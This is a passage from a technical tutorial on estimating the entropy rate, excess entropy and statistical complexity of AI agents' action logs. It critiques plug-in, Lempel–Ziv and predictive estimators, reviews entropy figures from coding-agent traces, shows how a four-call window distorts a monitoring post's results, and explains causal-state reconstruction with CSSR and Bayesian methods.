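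Averaging reduces the noise but leaves a bias that shrinks only as 1/log n, so a sequence must grow from a thousand symbols to a million to halve the bias. Gao and colleagues tested several estimators on a million binary symbols from processes with known entropy rates. The table gives each estimator's average error as a percentage of the true value. It includes two variants of Lempel–Ziv that average the match lengths differently.

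| Source of the data | Plug-in, blocks of 20 | Lempel–Ziv, two variants | Context tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent symbols | −0.1 | −14.5 and +10.0 | +0.04 |
| Markov, memory of 2 | +1.7 | −5.3 and −1.6 | +0.02 |
| Markov, memory of 10 | +10.0 | −2.7 and +6.2 | +0.8 |
| Hidden Markov, 3 states | +3.7 | −43.4 and +11.5 | +2.5 |

The plug-in figures use H(L)/L instead of the difference H(L) − H(L−1). Both approach h as L grows, but the ratio approaches it more slowly. For the toy agent, the ratio is still 0.76 at L = 10. This probably explains much of the 10% error on the process with a memory of ten. But Lempel–Ziv was still unreliable with a million symbols, and few operators will have that many from one unchanged agent.

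Gao and colleagues also describe how to estimate the random error of the fixed-window Lempel–Ziv variants. They resample the match lengths in blocks, because neighbouring values depend on each other, and recompute the entropy 1,000 times. For agent logs, whole sessions would be natural blocks. Resampling does not measure the bias, which was usually the larger problem for Lempel–Ziv in these simulations.

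### Predictive models

Context-tree weighting, the most accurate method in the table, estimates the entropy rate by predicting each symbol in the log from the ones before it. A context tree specifies how many previous symbols to use for each prediction, perhaps one after an edit but three after a test. The algorithm combines the predictions of all possible trees, giving more weight to small ones, and calculates the probability P of the entire log under this mixture. The estimate is −(1/n) log₂ P, where n is the number of symbols in the log.

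This estimate is too high on average, because the method has to learn the probabilities as it goes. The excess is small if a small tree describes the process. For the golden mean coding, with two contexts and 1,000 symbols, it is at most 0.017 bits per symbol. This bound does not apply to the even coding, which has no finite tree, but a version of the algorithm without a depth limit still converges to the true entropy rate.

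Any other model that gives probabilities for the next symbol can do the same job. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came next. If p is the true probability given the same context, then

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂(p/q).

The first term on the right is the true uncertainty given that context, which is never below h. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the extra bits that result from using the wrong probabilities, and is never negative. Cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the entropy rate. For example, suppose a model of the toy agent is correct except that it assigns a probability of 75% to another read after each read. Its cross-entropy is 0.736 bits, of which 0.069 bits comes from that mistake.

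The bound requires data the model was not trained on. A model can memorise its training log and score below the true entropy rate on it, which is a form of the plug-in bias. Memorising raises the cross-entropy on held-out data. One algorithm that Cho and colleagues tested built tens of thousands of states from the SWE-agent traces, and most of these states occurred too rarely for it to learn anything from them. Its cross-entropy was 4.28 bits, worse than the 2.85 bits of a model that used only the overall frequency of each symbol. The bound also holds only on average, so a small test set can give a figure slightly below h by chance.

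Large language models have made this method practical for very long contexts. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how well four open models predict English text. On web pages, the cross-entropy was still falling at a context of about 10,000 characters, whereas Shannon had thought, from his experiments with human guessers, that it levelled off at around 100. Poems seemed to reach a plateau, so how much earlier text helps prediction depends on the kind of text.

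Scheibner and colleagues also calculated each model's uncertainty, the entropy of its next-token forecast. For one model, Qwen3 8B, this was consistently lower than its cross-entropy, so the model was overconfident on average. A predictor's uncertainty therefore gives no bound on the entropy rate, and an operator who fits a predictor to an action stream should instead measure its cross-entropy on the actual events.

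### Entropy estimates from real traces

Cho and colleagues estimated conditional entropies for three collections of traces. Two come from the coding agents discussed earlier. The third, Mind2Web, contains 500 demonstrations of tasks on 137 websites. The table shows these entropies in bits per symbol, given zero to three previous symbols (h(1) to h(4)). The last column gives the held-out cross-entropy of a logistic regression model with contexts of order seven.

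| Dataset | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | Cross-entropy, order 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The Mind2Web estimates rise from 0.74 to 0.79 when the context grows from one symbol to two. The inequality for h(L) shows that the true entropies of a stationary process cannot rise with context length. Plug-in estimates cannot rise either if every context length uses the same positions in the log. The Mind2Web estimates probably rise because longer contexts leave out the openings of sessions, where the first symbol has no predecessor and the second has only one. These openings are a large share of the data because Mind2Web sessions average only about nine symbols. The toy agent's 14-symbol stretch showed a similar rise, from 0.643 to 0.656.

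The later fall to 0.68 is no more trustworthy, because seven symbols allow 2,401 strings of length four and the dataset has only about 3,000 positions with three predecessors. Errors of 0.05 bits matter here because the differences of interest are also small. Cho and colleagues found that the entropy rates of successful and failed runs differ by at most 0.07 bits.

On the two coding datasets, the estimates barely change when conditioned on three previous symbols instead of two. This plateau probably comes from turn-taking, though Cho and colleagues conclude from the table that the previous action mostly determines an agent's behaviour. When the agent in a SWE-agent trace is about to act, the last symbol is a user message and the one before it is the agent's previous action. The third symbol back is another user message, which adds almost no information, and the action before last is four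 symbols back. Tool results alternate with actions in much the same way in SWE-smith, where they make up 47% of symbols.

The cross-entropies support this explanation. On SWE-agent, the longer context lowers the cross-entropy to 0.69 bits. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy rate, so the rate should be no higher than about 0.69, and the plateau at 0.79 is too high. Per agent action, the estimate falls from about 1.6 bits to 1.4. SWE-smith shows a similar drop, from 0.55 to 0.46.

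This comparison is only approximate. With one previous symbol as context, the cross-entropy on SWE-agent is 1.07 bits, close to the 1.06 in the table. With no context, the two calculations give 2.85 and 2.16 bits. That gap is much larger than sampling error would produce, so the calculations must differ in some other way.

The true value may be lower. Cho and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from step to step, with contexts of up to 50 symbols. Its estimate for SWE-agent was 0.507 bits. They describe the neural models as within 0.05 bits of the logistic regression on datasets with small alphabets, but the gap on SWE-agent is 0.18 bits. They tested the LSTM on a single split and the regression with repeated cross-validation, so the gap could reflect longer memory or an easier test set. Testing both models on the same split would help distinguish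 these explanations.

### A window of four calls

Some monitoring tools estimate entropy from far fewer symbols than this. Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, a post that promotes a monitoring tool, compares the first four tool calls of each session with the last four. The sessions come from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and were run with GPT-4o and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents behave. Four calls would be too few to estimate entropy reliably for any model.

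Aegis computes the entropy of the tool names in each window and subtracts the late value from the early one. It counts a drop of at least 0.3 nats as a "collapse". Of the 812 sessions with eight or more calls, 39.8% met this threshold. The post reports two peaks in the distribution of drops, one near zero and one near 0.4 nats, with almost nothing between them. It interprets this as evidence that an agent's entropy either stays about the same or falls sharply.

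Four calls can produce only five entropy values:

| Calls per tool | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.562 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.693 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1.040 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.386 |

The smallest possible drops are 0, 0.131, 0.347 and 0.477 nats. No drop can fall between 0.131 and 0.347, so the middle of the histogram would be empty even if every agent narrowed its choice of tools gradually. The second peak is at the next two possible values, 0.347 and 0.477. The two-peaked pattern may therefore come entirely from the window.

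Chance alone also produces many collapses. If an agent always picked at random among four equally likely tools, the entropy of its early window would exceed that of its late window by at least 0.3 nats in 28% of sessions. Aegis reports nearly the same rate, 28.1%, for GPT-4o on shop tasks. Real agents don't choose tools uniformly, so this match doesn't prove that GPT-4o's behaviour was constant, but it does show that the rate is weak evidence of a change. The random agent would show an equally large increase just as often, so a simple check would be to count increases as well.

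Some of the narrowing is probably real. Sonnet's collapse rate on shop tasks was 48.2%, well above the random agent's. Entropy fell by at least 0.5 nats in 12.1% of all scored sessions, compared with 4.6% for the random agent. The average drop also grew with session length, from about zero at eight calls to about 0.6 nats at 26 or more, whereas an unchanging agent would average zero at every length. Cho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a newer version of the benchmark, where the entropy of symbols on shop tasks fell from 2.32 bits in the first third of a session to 2.03 in the last.

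Aegis acknowledges that narrowing can be appropriate, because an agent needs fewer tools once it has found the customer's order. The measure, an action entropy H(1), also ignores the sequence of calls within each window. An operator estimating even h(2) from four calls would have only three pairs to count.

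## Excess entropy and statistical complexity

An agent whose behaviour has structure can have the same entropy rate as one whose behaviour has none. The toy agent that reads, edits and tests has an entropy rate of 0.667 bits per symbol, and so would an agent that ignored its own past, reading 82.6% of the time and otherwise editing. Excess entropy, the information that the past gives about the future, is 0.918 bits for the toy agent and zero for the agent that ignores its past. Statistical complexity, the information about the past that the best predictor must store, also distinguishes the two agents.

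### Three forms of excess entropy

An observer who looks only at short blocks overestimates the entropy rate. The excess entropy E is the sum of these overestimates over all block lengths:

E = Σ [h(L) − h], for L = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

When reads, edits and tests have separate labels, only L = 1 contributes, so E = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. Only L = 1 contributes in the golden mean coding too, which merges reads with tests, so E = 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits. In the even coding, which merges edits with tests, every block length contributes. The contributions for L = 1 and L = 2 are 0.252 and 0.207 bits, and each later one is half the one two places before it, so the sum is 2 × (0.252 + 0.207) = 0.918 bits. Crutchfield and Feldman estimated 0.902 bits for this process from blocks of limited length. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009)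 gives the exact value, log₂ 3 − ⅔ ≈ 0.918 bits.

Block entropy leads to the same number. Since H(L) is the sum of h(1) to h(L), adding up the overestimates as far as L gives H(L) − hL, and so

E = lim [H(L) − hL], as L grows.

As L grows, H(L) approaches a straight line with slope h and vertical intercept E. With separate labels, the toy agent's line is 0.918 + 0.667L.

E is also the mutual information between the past and the future. An observer who knows the whole past has h bits of uncertainty about each new symbol as it arrives, which makes hL bits for the next L symbols. An observer who knows nothing of the past has H(L) bits of uncertainty about those L symbols. The difference, H(L) − hL, is the information that the past gives about them, and it approaches E as L grows.

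Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, call E the cost of amnesia. If a monitor of the toy agent crashes and loses its history, its total prediction loss after the restart is 0.918 bits higher. With separate labels, all of the extra loss occurs on the first symbol. In the even coding, it is spread over many symbols, because the monitor may have to wait for a read before it knows whether the current run of W's is odd or even.

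Using short blocks underestimates E. An operator who knew the exact probabilities of all six-symbol blocks in the even coding, and used h(6) in place of h, would get H(6) − 6h(6) = 0.49 bits, about half the true value. Too little data can lead to an overestimate. With the plug-in estimates for blocks of five in the toy agent's 14-symbol stretch, the same formula gives 3.10 bits, more than three times the true value. When no block in a log repeats, the formula gives a high E even if the log has no long-range pattern.

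### Causal states and the ε-machine

A predictor doesn't need to store the whole past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, assign two pasts to the same causal state if both pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future.

The toy agent has two causal states. Pasts that end in a read or a test all imply the same future, so they form one state, "open". Pasts that end in an edit form a second state, "pending", because a test must follow.

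Two pasts belong to the same causal state only if they give the same probabilities for the entire future, not just the next symbol. Suppose an agent repeats the loop read, read, edit forever. Its next action is a read both after an edit and after the first of the two reads. But the action after that is a read in the first case and an edit in the second, so these two pasts belong to different causal states.

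The causal states and the transitions between them make up the ε-machine. The toy agent's ε-machine has the same shape under all three codings, and only the symbols on the transitions differ:

| Coding | Open to open | Open to pending | Pending to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | R, probability ½ | E, probability ½ | T, certain |
| Read and test merged (golden mean) | O, probability ½ | E, probability ½ | O, certain |
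| Edit and test merged (even) | R, probability ½ | W, probability ½ | W, certain |

In an ε-machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Once a monitor has identified the current state, it can therefore update that state with each new symbol the agent produces. This property also lets us compute the entropy rate directly, by averaging the uncertainty about the next symbol over the states.

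Statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of the causal states:

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the long-run share of time in state s. The toy agent is in the open state two thirds of the time and in the pending state one third, so C is 0.918 bits under every coding. One bit of memory would be enough to record which of two states the agent is in. The average is slightly lower because the states are not equally likely, so an operator tracking many independent agents could compress the record.

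The name "statistical complexity" is also used for a different measure. *Statistical Measures of Complexity* examines a proposal by López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet to multiply a distribution's entropy by its squared distance from the uniform distribution. The toy agent uses its three actions equally often, so this measure is zero for its bar chart, even though its actions follow a clear rule. Crutchfield and Feldman criticise related measures that multiply the entropy rate by its distance from the maximum, because such a product depends only on randomness and contains no information about memory.

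### Why no predictor does better with less

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict a process's future as well as any model based on its past can, and that no equally good predictor stores less information.

No predictor does better than one that uses causal states. Any predictor with a memory sorts pasts into groups and makes one forecast per group. The past determines the group, so knowing only the group leaves at least as much uncertainty about the future as knowing the past itself. Knowing the causal state leaves the same uncertainty as knowing the whole past, because all the pasts in one state have the same distribution over futures.

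The proof that causal states are the smallest such memory starts with any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well. If one of its groups contained pasts from two causal states, the forecast for that group would be a mixture of two different distributions. The entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the grouping would predict worse, which contradicts the assumption. Each group must therefore fit inside a single causal state, apart from pasts that have zero probability. Knowing the group then reveals the causal state, so the entropy of the groups is at least C. Shalizi and Crutchfield also show that an equally predictive grouping with entropy exactly C must have the same states under different names.

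For example, a monitor of the toy agent could store the last action. It would predict just as well, but it would store log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits instead of 0.918, because it would needlessly distinguish reads from tests. An operator could overestimate C in the same way by computing the entropy of the states in Cho and colleagues' automata, which have one state per type of action.

The theorems assume a stationary process with known probabilities and a predictor that sees only the process's own past. An AI agent also responds to users' requests and to the contents of files. A monitor that read these could predict the agent's actions better than one that used only the causal states of the action stream, and it might need more or less memory.

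The minimum also applies only to prediction. Generating a sequence with the right statistics can take less memory. Suppose an agent either reads or edits at each step, and switches between the two with probability p. If p is exactly ½, its actions are like fair coin flips, so there is one causal state and C = 0. If p is 0.49, its last action helps slightly in predicting the next, so there are two equally likely causal states and C = 1 bit. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017) describes a three-state machine that generates such sequences with less than 1 bit of state entropy for some values of p close to ½. The machine behaves like a fair coin most of the time and uses its other states only to produce the small deviations.

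In the same example, C can jump when behaviour barely changes. When p moves from 0.50 to 0.49, C rises from 0 to 1 bit, while E rises from 0 to only 0.0003 bits. An operator would need about 10,000 symbols for the difference in p to reach two standard errors.

### The gap between E and C

Excess entropy can never exceed statistical complexity. The causal state contains everything the past reveals about the future, so the mutual information between past and future equals the mutual information between state and future. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity, so

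E = I(state; future) ≤ H(state) = C.

The gap C − E is the uncertainty about the current causal state that remains for someone who sees the entire future. Mahoney and colleagues call it crypticity. Here are the values for the toy agent:

| Coding | h | E | C | C − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |
| Read and test merged (golden mean) | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
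| Edit and test merged (even) | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

With separate labels, the observer can tell the state from the next symbol, because a test can come only from the pending state and a read or an edit only from the open state. In the even coding, the observer counts the W's before the next R. An even number, including zero, means the agent was in the open state, and an odd number means it was in the pending state.

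The golden mean coding hides some of this information. If the next symbol is an E, the agent was in the open state. If it is an O, which has probability ⅔, the action is equally likely to be a read from the open state or a test from the pending state. Both actions leave the agent in the open state, so later symbols can't distinguish them. The remaining uncertainty about the agent's original state averages ⅔ × 1 = 0.667 bits, which leaves E = 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits. A predictor still needs to know whether the agent has just edited, because that determines whether an edit can come next. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) describes crypticity as information that a predictor needs now but must erase later.

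A low E therefore doesn't rule out a lot of structure. In *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009) point out that a highly structured process can produce symbols that look almost independent. They compare the extreme case, in which E is zero but the structure remains, to perfect encryption.

Statistical complexity (C) can depend on the direction of time, although the entropy rate (h) and excess entropy (E) cannot. Take an agent that works in pairs of actions. Half of its pairs are two searches, a quarter are two edits, and a quarter are an edit followed by a search. Predicting this agent's later actions from earlier ones requires 1.50 bits of memory, but reconstructing its earlier actions from later ones requires 1.41 bits. E is 1.16 bits in both directions.

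The inequality gives a rough lower bound on C for real agents. Cho and colleagues estimated h(1) to h(4) for the SWE-agent traces. If their cross-entropy of 0.69 bits is used in place of h, the first four overestimates add up to about 2.0 bits, so E and C should both be at least that large. Turn-taking accounts for one of these bits, because both the past and the future show whose turn it is. The bound is rough because the block entropies and the cross-entropy came from calculations that did not fully agree.

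All of this applies to symbol sequences without exact timing. Marzen and Crutchfield note that C is not always an upper bound on E when the data include continuous waiting times.

### Fixed loops and random choice

Suppose an agent repeats a loop whose shortest repeating pattern has p steps. Once an observer knows the agent's place in the loop, every later action is certain, so h is zero. The p places are equally likely and each is a causal state, so C = log₂ p. The place can be determined exactly from either the past or the future, so E is also log₂ p. Arigbabu's course-planning agent takes the same five steps in every session. With a marker after each session, its stream is a loop of six symbols, so C and E are both log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

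These values depend only on the length of the loop. Crutchfield and Feldman compare three loops of five binary symbols, written here as EERRR, ERRRR and ERERE, with R for read and E for edit. All three have an entropy rate of h = 0 and an excess entropy of E = 2.32 bits, but an observer who starts watching at a random moment needs an average of 2.4 symbols to work out the agent's place in EERRR, 2.8 in ERRRR and 3.2 in ERERE.

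An agent that chooses every action independently has E = C = 0, whatever the probabilities of its actions, because every past gives the same probabilities for future actions and there is therefore only one causal state. An agent that repeats a single action forever also has E = C = 0, since its loop has length one and log₂ 1 is zero. The entropy rate distinguishes this agent from the random one.

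### When statistical complexity is infinite

The toy agent's causal states are easy to identify because its last action, or a simple count, shows where it is in its routine. But many agents have internal stages that the log doesn't show. Suppose an agent is either gathering information or ready to edit, and its log contains only reads and edits. While gathering, it always reads, and after each read it has a 50% chance of becoming ready. When ready, it reads or edits with equal chance. After an edit, it returns to gathering.

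This is a version of the simple nondeterministic source, one of Crutchfield and Feldman's examples. An observer can count the reads but can't see when the agent becomes ready. After k reads, the chance that the next action is an edit is k / (2k + 2). This is ¼ after one read, ⅓ after two and ⅜ after three, and it keeps rising toward ½. Each count gives a different forecast, so the agent has infinitely many causal states, although it has only three internal states. Long runs of reads are rare, which keeps C finite at about 2.71 bits. E is only 0.147 bits, so an operator who measured E alone would think the agent had almost no memory.

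In this example, every edit resets the observer's knowledge. Without such resets, C is usually infinite. Suppose an agent occasionally switches between a careful mode and a hasty mode without any visible sign, and the two modes use the same actions in different proportions. After each action, the best predictor updates its probability that the agent is in the careful mode. This probability depends on the whole past, and different pasts typically lead to different values.

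*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) shows that, for processes with finitely many hidden states (hidden Markov processes), the best predictor typically needs uncountably many causal states and C diverges. There are exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, the observer's belief about the hidden state takes infinitely many values, but they all imply the same forecast. The process is a fair coin, with a single causal state and C = 0.

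Jurgens and Crutchfield replace the infinite C with the rate at which it diverges. They divide the range of possible beliefs into cells of width ε and compute the entropy of the cells, which grows roughly as d log₂(1/ε) as ε shrinks. Here d is the statistical complexity dimension, which is at most 1 when there are two hidden modes. If d were 0.5, reducing the cell width from 0.1 to 0.001 would add about 3.3 bits to the measured complexity. Two operators who used different cell widths would therefore report different values of C for the same agent.

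E stays finite in such cases. Once the current mode is known, the past gives no further information about the future, so E cannot exceed the entropy of the mode, which is at most 1 bit for two modes. Processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate may also have an infinite E. An example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts from a single symbol and repeatedly replaces each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10. Its entropy rate is zero, but h(L) falls only in proportion to 1/L, so the overestimates add up to infinity. Ellison and colleagues cite work in which the E of natural language grows with the square root of the number of characters. This result is for text and doesn't show how E behaves for an agent's actions.

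If sessions are independent and limited in length, C is finite even for an agent with hidden modes, because each session marker returns the predictor to the same starting point. C can still be too large to estimate, because the causal state can depend on every symbol since the last marker, and C can be as large as the entropy of that string of symbols. For sessions of 50 actions with 1.4 bits of uncertainty per action, the upper limit is about 40 bits. A log of a million symbols cannot give an estimate above 20 bits, because it can contain at most a million different states.

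## Reconstructing causal states from a finite log

The toy agent's causal states follow from its rule. An operator who doesn't know an agent's rule has to infer the states from a log, by counting what comes after each stretch of history. The estimate of statistical complexity, C, then depends on the method's settings and the length of the log as well as on the agent.

### Splitting histories into states

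*Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi, 2004) describes a method called causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR). CSSR starts with all histories in one state, as if the agent had no memory, and adds states only when the data contradict this.

CSSR starts with histories of one symbol and extends them by one older symbol at a time. For each longer history, it compares the frequencies of the next symbol with those of the state that contains the shorter history. If a statistical test finds no significant difference, the longer history joins that state. Otherwise, CSSR looks for another existing state that fits and creates a new one only if none does.

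The even coding of the toy agent's log, which merges edits and tests into W, shows how this works. With enough data, the important steps are:

| History | Chance that R comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | First state |
| R | 1/2 | New state |
| W | 1/4 | New state |
| RW | 0 | New state |
| WW | 1/3 | Joins the first state |
| RWW | 1/2 | Joins the state of R |

This gives four states, but two of them contain only histories without a read, such as W and WW. An observer with such a history can't tell whether the current run of W's has odd or even length. The first read removes this ambiguity permanently, so CSSR deletes both states. The remaining two are the toy agent's true causal states, open and pending.

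Different causal states can predict the same next symbol. In the previous section's loop of read, read, edit, two of the three causal states predict a read with certainty, so the tests merge them. But a read from the merged state sometimes leads back to it and sometimes leads to the state where an edit is certain. CSSR therefore splits any state from which the same symbol can lead to different states. It repeats this until the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state, which gives the loop its correct three states.

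Shalizi and Crutchfield showed that if the states give the best prediction of the next symbol and each new symbol determines the next state, an observer can predict as far ahead as needed by repeatedly predicting one symbol and updating the state.

Shalizi and Shalizi report that CSSR finds the correct states with probability approaching 1 as the log grows. The result requires that the statistics of the agent's behavior don't change over time, and that the agent has finitely many causal states, each identified by some finite history.

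### The two settings

The operator chooses a maximum history length and a significance level α, which is the probability that a test finds a difference where none exists.

If the maximum history length is too short, CSSR misses states or connects them wrongly. The even coding needs histories of at least three symbols, since RWW is the shortest history showing that the agent returns from the pending state to the open state. The 16-symbol loop from the section on entropy rates needs histories of 12 symbols.

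A longer maximum history length means more tests and therefore more false differences. With two symbols and histories up to ten symbols long, there are 2,046 histories to test. If the agent had no memory, about 100 of these tests would show a difference by chance at α = 0.05, and about two at α = 0.001.

Even one such error can greatly increase the estimate of C. Suppose an agent reads or edits with equal chance at every step, and CSSR wrongly gives the history RRR its own state. CSSR then also needs separate states for zero, one and two reads since the last edit, to track when the agent reaches RRR. The four states have probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, so the estimate of C is 1.75 bits, although the true value is zero.

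A smaller α makes these errors rarer but also hides small real differences. The choice of α can matter in any finite log, but its effect disappears as the log grows without limit.

### How long the histories can be

The amount of data limits how long the histories can be. Shalizi and Shalizi cite a theorem that the estimated probabilities of strings of length L converge if L stays below log N / h, where N is the number of symbols in the log and h is the entropy rate. The operator usually doesn't know h, but h can't exceed log |A|, where |A| is the size of the alphabet, so the cautious limit is log N / log |A|. For an alphabet of 24 symbols and a log of 10,000 events, this limit is 9.21 / 3.18 = 2.9, so histories can be about three symbols long.

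Even this may be too long for the statistical test. CSSR often uses a chi-squared test, which is reliable only if each combination of history and next symbol has an expected count of at least a few events. Kimpson and O'Leary (2026), in *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, estimate this count as N / |A|^(L+1). Here are both limits for a log of 10,000 events, requiring an expected count of at least five:

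| Symbols in the alphabet | Cautious limit, log N / log \|A\| | Longest history with enough counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 42 | 2.5 | 1 |

The last column assumes that all strings are equally common. In real agent logs most strings never occur, so the common ones have higher counts, which allows somewhat longer histories. Substituting the cross-entropy of 0.69 bits from the SWE-agent traces for h makes log N / h about 19 symbols. The practical limit probably lies between these figures. In a log that alternates between actions and results, though, a history of three symbols contains at most two of the agent's actions.

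Garrone reconstructs causal states without significance tests in his study of simulated caregivers. He chooses the history length with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter. He then groups histories whose next-symbol probabilities lie within a fixed distance of each other, leaving out rare histories.

This method also favours short histories when the alphabet is large. With 24 symbols, extending the history from one symbol to two adds 12,696 parameters. For 10,000 events, this adds about 84,000 bits to the penalty, but perfect prediction could save at most 46,000 bits. The criterion would therefore choose one symbol over two whatever the agent did, and an operator who used it could wrongly conclude that only the last action matters.

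### How the estimate changes with the length of the log

Shalizi and Shalizi tested CSSR on the even process and on a process with seven causal states, using α = 0.001. The table shows the average number of states it found:

| Symbols in the log | Even process (2 states) | Seven-state process |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

CSSR never found the correct states of the even process from 100 symbols, and found them only sporadically from 1,000. Most agent sessions are too short to give a reliable estimate even for this simple process, so an operator has to combine many sessions.

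If an agent has infinitely many causal states, the estimate of C keeps rising as the log grows. One example is the previous section's agent that gathers information until it is ready to edit, for which every number of reads since the last edit is a separate causal state. These states become harder to distinguish as the number of reads grows, because their chances of an edit get closer together. At α = 0.001, a test needs roughly 800 symbols to separate one read from two or more, 5,000 to separate two from three or more, and 20,000 to separate three from four or more. CSSR would therefore give approximately these results:

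| Symbols in the log | States found | Estimated C in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.98 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.28 |
| No limit | Infinitely many | 2.71 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. An operator who compared a week's log with a year's log could mistake this increase for a change in behaviour. Comparisons of C should therefore use logs of equal length, with the same α and maximum history length.

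### Averaging over candidate machines

CSSR gives a single machine with no measure of uncertainty. In *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013) instead calculate the probability of each of 36,660 candidate machines, given the data. The candidates have two symbols and up to five states, and each specifies which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

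The method traces the log through each candidate machine from each possible starting state. If the log requires a transition that the machine lacks, the machine could not have produced the log from that state. Otherwise, the method counts how often the log uses each transition and calculates the probability of the log, averaged over all possible transition probabilities. It then averages over the starting states and multiplies the result by exp(−β × number of states), which favours small machines when β is positive.

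The toy agent's 14-symbol stretch, RRWWWWRWWRRRWW in the even coding, is short enough to calculate by hand. Consider just two candidates. A machine with one state has to account for six R's and eight W's, and the average probability of the log is

6! × 8! / 15! = 1/45,045.

The even machine can only have started in the open state, since the pending state can't produce an R. From the open state, the agent read six times and started a pair of W's four times. The second W of each pair was certain. The average probability is therefore

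½ × 6! × 4! / 11! = 1/4,620,

where the factor of ½ comes from averaging over the two starting states. The data favour the even machine by almost 10 to 1.

Strelioff and Crutchfield use β = 4 in most of their examples, so each extra state makes a machine about 55 times less probable before any data are seen. With this penalty, the one-state machine is favoured by 5.6 to 1. About ten more typical symbols would reverse the result.

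To estimate C, the method repeatedly draws a machine, a starting state and a set of transition probabilities according to how probable they are, and calculates C for each draw. The paper uses 50,000 draws to get an average and a 95% credible interval, the range that contains C with 95% probability given the model and the data. With the two candidates above and β = 4, about 85% of the draws would give C = 0 and the rest would mostly give 0.6 to 1 bit, for an average of about 0.13 bits. Without the penalty (β = 0), the average would be nearly 0.8 bits, so the prior preference for small machines largely determines the estimate when the log is this short.

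An operator who kept only the most probable machine at β = 4 would report C = 0 with no uncertainty, despite a 15% probability that the agent has memory. Strelioff and Crutchfield therefore recommend averaging over all candidate machines, especially when data are scarce.

The method is hard to apply to a full agent log because the number of candidate machines grows quickly with the number of states. For only two symbols, there are 1,388 machines with four states, 35,186 with five, and about two billion with up to eight. With 24 symbols, an operator would have to choose a short list of plausible machines by hand.

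The 36,660 candidates also can represent memory only when it makes some sequences impossible, as in the even process. If an agent usually tests after an edit but sometimes does something else, and every sequence is possible, the only candidate that fits is the single-state one. The paper leaves machines without this restriction to a sequel.

### Small samples in practice

In a July 2026 study, Kimpson and O'Leary used CSSR on limited data to investigate whether the waiting times between fast radio bursts are independent. These bursts are millisecond flashes of radio waves, and some sources produce them repeatedly. They sorted each source's waiting times into four equally common classes, from shortest to longest, and ran CSSR with histories of up to five symbols and α = 0.001.

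They repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffled copies of each sequence. Shuffling keeps all the waiting times but destroys their order, so any memory found in a shuffled copy is an error.

| Source | Waiting times | C in bits | Shuffled copies with C at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRB 20121102A | 1,613 | 1.116 | 0.5% |
| FRB 20201124A | 877 | 0.986 | 0.9% |
| FRB 20220912A | 193 | 0 | 16.0% |

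The shuffled copies were essential because the expected counts, about 0.4 or less per combination, were far too low for the chi-squared test. Running the same procedure on the copies shows how often it finds memory by mistake. For the first two sources, the copies had an average C of about 0.1 bits, but some reached 0.7 to 0.8 bits. Without this comparison, an operator who saw such a value might wrongly conclude that the agent has memory.

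The first two results are fairly strong evidence that the waiting times are not independent. Both remain significant at the 5% level after a correction for the four alphabet sizes tried per source, but narrowly miss that threshold after a stricter correction for all twelve tests in the study.

The values of C are much less certain. Kimpson and O'Leary built new sequences by drawing blocks of consecutive waiting times at random, and recalculated C for each. The 95% intervals ran from 0 to about 1.6 bits for both sources, because the test either found a second state, giving roughly 1 bit, or found none. For the first source, deleting 72 of the 1,652 bursts at random reduced C below 0.5 bits in 80% of trials. A drop in C from 1 bit to zero between two agent logs could likewise be due to small sampling differences.

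The paper also tests whether the memory arose within observing sessions or between them. For the first source, C fell to zero without histories that crossed from one session to the next. For the second, excluding them made almost no difference. But when the waiting times within each session were shuffled, C still averaged 0.45 bits, and 13% of the shuffled copies matched or exceeded the real value. The paper concludes that the memory mostly reflects differences between sessions, such as how active the source was that day.

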